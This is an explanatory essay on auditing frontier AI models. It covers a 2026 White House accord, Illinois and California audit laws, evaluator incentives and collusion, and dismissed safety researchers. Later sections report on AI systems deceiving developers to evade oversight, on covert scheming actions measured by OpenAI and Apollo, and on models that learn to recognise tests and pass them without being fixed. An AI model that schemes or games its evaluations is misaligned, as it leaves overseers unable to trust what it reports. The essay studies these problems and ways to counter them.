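On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary promises. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole arrangement. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they did not agree on a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, so each company can still choose its own auditor and method.

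In October, Trump created a task force on AI. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says that the task force will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Nothing published by early October gave it a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI presented its November agreements as supporting its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

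In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of the largest AI developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue and models that take a very large amount of computing power to train. Starting in 2028, auditors will check whether each developer follows its own published safety framework. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general will receive the full report, and the public will see a redacted summary, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Developers must also report serious incidents within 72 hours, including cases where a model, outside a controlled test, deceives its developer to evade oversight in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

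Illinois's law requires developers to hire their own auditors, according to the law firm Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. Gujarat had the same arrangement before the experiment, and its regulator also received the full reports. Illinois could adopt the cheapest part of Gujarat's reform by having a second team repeat a random sample of each auditor's tests. TechNet, an industry group, raised a different objection in WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), that the law would have private auditors make highly subjective judgments. The objection has some force, since a judgment about whether a safety framework is adequate is harder to check than a measurement of sulphur dioxide in a chimney. New York's law requires only one audit, when a developer becomes large enough to be covered.

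A California bill introduced in 2025, AB 1405, would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law requires, and would let the public report misconduct by them. The enrolment requirement resembles the certificates that Gujarat already issued, which did little without re-checks.

California also became OpenAI's opponent in court in the week of the November agreements, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company. He alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If the case goes ahead, the state could demand internal documents that OpenAI's chosen evaluators have no right to see.

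### Setting the terms

Payment per flaw suits failures that a judge can reproduce, as in a bug bounty, and it costs little when flaws are rare. But it rewards speculative reports and gives evaluators no reason to document carefully that a model passed. A flat fee doesn't reward false accusations, but it pays the same for a superficial test as for a thorough one. Paying for accuracy requires something to check the evaluator's result against, either a second measurement or a flaw planted in advance. A buyer could combine these methods by paying a flat fee for a fixed set of tests, re-checking some of them, and adding a reward for any proven flaw outside the set.

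Penalties for false claims deter guesses, but they also deter true claims that are hard to prove. A penalty should therefore probably depend on whether the evaluator was careless or made the claim up, rather than on whether she convinced the judge. Many evaluators already face an informal penalty for true and false claims alike, because the developer can decline to invite them back. Suppose an evaluator values future access at 500 and the credit for publishing a flaw at 100, and expects a one in four chance that the developer will end her access if she publishes. Publishing loses her 125 on average in future access and gains her only 100 in credit, so she has a reason to keep quiet even if she is certain of the flaw.

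The auditing game with the hidden objective suggested that deeper access helps evaluators find more. Developers fear that evaluators will take secrets to rivals, and the restrictions in the OpenAI pilot addressed that concern without preventing useful findings. Restrictions on which staff evaluators may question are harder to justify, because employees can raise issues that evaluators did not ask about.

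A government can supply the evaluator instead. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025 under a voluntary agreement, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Its staff found two security weaknesses that they first thought were useless to an attacker, then worked out how to exploit them. A state institute doesn't depend on the developer's fees, but it needs the developer's invitation unless a law gives it a right of entry. It may also share the government's wish to protect a national industry, as critics suspected of BaFin in the Wirecard case.

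The evaluator's equipment may also be faulty. After test environments let models reach real systems, the commentary in SC Media argued that contracts should make evaluators notify every customer whose tests ran on a faulty set-up, even if the fault was discovered during someone else's test. Customers should also be able to ask which of their past tests the fault affected.

Developers' terms of service often forbid the probing that finds flaws, so a researcher without a contract who publishes a flaw may lose her account or face a lawsuit. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a legal safe harbour, a promise that developers will not punish people who test in good faith and follow set rules. It also proposes a standard form for reporting flaws and a centre that passes each report to every company it concerns, because a trick that works on one model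 often works on others. Someone other than the developer has to decide what counts as good faith, or the safe harbour protects only the critics whom the developer likes. Wider sharing also gives more people the chance to leak a flaw before anyone has repaired it, and someone would need to sort the reports, a task that overwhelmed the curl maintainers.

Employees need protection too, since they often know where to look. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak said the company told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI says that the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with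 raising safety concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and that all three warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but the dispute could discourage honest employees either way. An employee who doesn't know what counts as a leak will say less to an evaluator. Written rules about what staff may share would help, and so would a reporting channel independent of the employer. The Illinois law will prohibit retaliation and require anonymous reporting channels from 2028, but those channels are inside the company.

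Evaluators and developers may also collude. Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) models a supervisor who can hide evidence about a worker but can't forge it, and whom the worker can pay to hide it. The employer can prevent this by paying the supervisor at least as much to reveal the evidence as the worker would pay to hide it. If a serious flaw would delay a release and cost a developer $100 million, matching that sum is unrealistic, and such a reward would also strongly tempt anyone who could fake a flaw.

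Tirole's model also implies that collusion can be reduced by giving the worker, here the developer, less to lose. For example, penalties could be lighter for flaws that a developer discloses itself, though this weakens the deterrent. Random assignment makes collusion harder because it is harder for the two sides to build trust. Repeat testing makes it riskier, because an evaluator who knows that a second team may repeat her tests could be exposed if she leaves something out. Random assignment is difficult while only a few organisations can do the work, but even two qualified teams could re-check each other's results.

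### Auditing a model or training on the findings

When an evaluator finds a flaw, the developer can use the finding to decide whether to release the model, or can train the model until the flaw no longer appears. Training may remove the flaw, but it rewards any change that helps the model pass the evaluator's test, including learning to recognise the test. The model is then being trained to satisfy the evaluator, much as approval training trained it to satisfy human raters.

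Suppose that 20 of 100 candidate models are deceptive and a test catches 16 of them. If the developer discards those 16, 4 of the remaining 84 models (4.8%) are deceptive. If the developer instead retrains the 16 until they pass, and half of them stop being deceptive while the other half only learn to pass, 12 of the 100 models are deceptive. That is better than the original 20% but worse than 4.8%, and running the same test again won't reveal the problem. Retraining is as safe as discarding only if it repairs about 95% of the models that failed.

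Retraining an expensive model costs much less than discarding it, so developers will usually retrain. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes retraining done with Apollo Research. The two organizations built tests for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task, and trained models to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

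Some rare but serious failures remained, and OpenAI warned that the models may have become better at recognising tests. Recognition alone probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. If o3 had behaved well only when it recognised a test and otherwise acted as before, it would have had to recognise about 97% of them. But the tests can't show how much of the remaining improvement would carry over to situations that don't look like tests.

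The problem seems to have grown since. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote in an open statement quoted by NPR that models notice so much about their circumstances that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research was more reassuring in the same report, saying there is strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. But even without a long-term goal, a model can pass a test without being fixed if its training rewards passing.

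A developer can keep some tests out of training, or give them to an evaluator who reports only whether the model passed. Trębacz and colleagues keep OpenAI's code reviewer separate from the checks they use in training, partly for other reasons. This separation becomes less effective with use, because a developer who retrains after each failure and repeats the test is selecting for models that pass, even if the test never enters the training data. New tests, and evaluators whose methods the developer hasn't seen, slow this down.

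An evaluator can also examine a model's training. Apollo will check whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for subverting oversight, and METR will be able to sample saved versions of a model from the training run it examines. By comparing versions saved before and after a repair, an evaluator may be able to tell whether the flaw disappeared or the model merely stopped showing it.
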